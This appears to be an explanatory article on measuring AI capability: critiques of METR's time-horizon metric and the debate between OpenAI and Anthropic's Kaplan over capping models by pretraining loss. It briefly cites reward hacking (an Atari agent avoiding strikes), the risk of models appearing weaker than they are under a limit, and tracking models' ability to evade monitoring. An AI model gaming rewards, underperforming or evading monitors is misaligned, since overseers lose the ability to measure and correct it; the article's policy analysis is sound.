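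The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Among tasks that took people the same amount of time, models did worse on the messier ones.

Automatic scoring can make a model look more capable than it is. A program may pass every automated test and still be code that a colleague would send back. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when their work was assessed as a whole than when it was scored automatically. An automatic score is a good measure of success when passing the test is the whole job, as in some cyberattacks, but it is much weaker evidence that someone could use the result without further work.

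Like Atari scores measured against reference players, time horizons also depend on which people set the standard. METR generally times skilled professionals who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours, and an experienced member of staff might finish them in minutes.

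Data from inside AI companies suggests that time horizons on everyday work could be much shorter than METR's measure shows. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used a broader capability index to estimate that the leading models would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's measure on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own staff's work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gaps fell to 33 and 41 times when the same models were compared on both sides.

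The direction of this gap is easier to accept than its size. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. But Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and some of the work people give a model may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. In the one-hour example, this would cut the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to less than 4. If 20% were impossible, a model would have to complete all the others to reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection, but we can't tell from a 33-fold gap how much of it comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

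### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

METR's main reply to critics is that the growth in horizons has held up under several checks. Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, with an even shorter doubling time. They also found that models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, although the models did worse on the messier ones. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise how METR calculates the horizons, do not dispute the exponential trend. Epoch AI's index, built from many benchmarks, shows progress speeding up in 2024, as METR's measure does.

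In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

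An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given length only 3.3 doublings later than the chart shows, which is less than two years at the original pace, or about 13 months if horizons double every four months. The measure is therefore useful for judging how fast models are improving. But whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards depends on the actual length of its horizon, so a tenfold error could easily change a developer's decision.

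The trend could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people. The recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need, so recent models' horizons would be too low compared with earlier ones, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

METR also replies that it never offered the horizon as a forecast for every kind of work. Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but only on software tasks, and they warned that real work might be different. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that such a clear trend suggests the measure captures something real, and that it is useful as a common unit for very different tasks. Both points can be true even if the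 horizon does little to predict performance on a particular job.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the aim was to preserve "humanity's control over its own future".

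*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

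They suggested perplexity as a shared measure. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely continuations.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier and published the company's own scores. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity in the usual sense can't be lower than 1, so these figures are presumably loss, the logarithm of perplexity. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

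That small range covers the progress from fluent conversation to results on open mathematical problems. Unlike a time horizon, a loss doesn't mean anything to a non-specialist, and someone has to find out what a model can do at each value. But developers can measure loss on a partly trained model, before anyone has prepared a test task, and they don't have to keep writing longer tasks as models improve.

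### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But he wrote that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

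First, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. The Japanese news site oaoage gives Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Anthropic uses the capability index in the table, where higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
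| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores lower on the index than o1 and o3. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable according to its index score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

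Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change a model's loss by training the model or formatting the test differently. Developers usually want their models to look as capable as possible, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look weaker. A company could report a worse loss without giving up much useful ability, so the people checking the limit would have to look for models that seem weaker than they are.

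The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which adds ability without counting towards the limit. Kaplan argues that this could be more dangerous. Rewards can teach a system behaviour its designers did not intend, as with the Atari agent that avoided strikes in Bowling.

These objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki called for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan agree that one number is not enough. They differ more on how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

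Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that AI companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Neither loss nor a time horizon can reveal these things, but Anthropic offers the measurements as information for the public, not as a limit.

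### What one number offers an agreement

Rival companies need to know when a limit applies, and a single number makes this easy to state. If they agree to use ten tests instead, a new model might exceed the limit on two and be far below it on the other eight. Unless the agreement says how to combine the results, the model's developer can argue that the two high scores don't matter. A rule that any one high score counts would settle the argument but cause more false alarms. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a model had crossed the limit, and the errors were independent, at least one of the ten would do so about 40% of the time.

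A single number also lets companies commit to a rule before they know how their next model will perform, and it leaves them less room to reinterpret that rule afterwards. This matters most when companies don't trust each other, because a company that stops needs to know that its competitors will stop at the same point.

For now, loss provides only part of this advantage. According to oaoage, each company uses its own code to measure loss, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A shared limit would need a common text that no model had seen in training, a common scoring method, and a tester that all the companies trust.

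An agreement could use the number only as a trigger. When a model crossed the limit, its developer would have to run a fuller set of tests before continuing. This would keep the limit clear without relying on one score to measure every danger. The agreement would still need a second trigger for reinforcement learning, because o3 gained much of its ability with almost no change in loss from GPT-4o.
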